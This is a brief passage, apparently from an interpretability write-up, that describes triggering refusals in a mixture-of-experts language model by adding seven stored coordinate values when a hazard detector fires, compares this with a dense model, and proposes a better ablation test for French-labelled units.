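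In a second, more successful test, the researchers stored seven coordinate values from one example of a refusal and added them whenever a detector flagged a request as hazardous. The next word then began a refusal for 99 of 100 hazardous requests and 9 of 100 harmless ones. Seven values chosen in the same way from the dense model had no effect. The dense model may still have a refusal direction, spread over hundreds of coordinates, that would steer it just as well. The experiment also examined only one word of each answer.

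When a test removes only one unit, duplicates in other experts can also hide that unit's role. A better test would remove all units labeled French at once and compare the damage on French text with the damage from removing equally active units with other labels.
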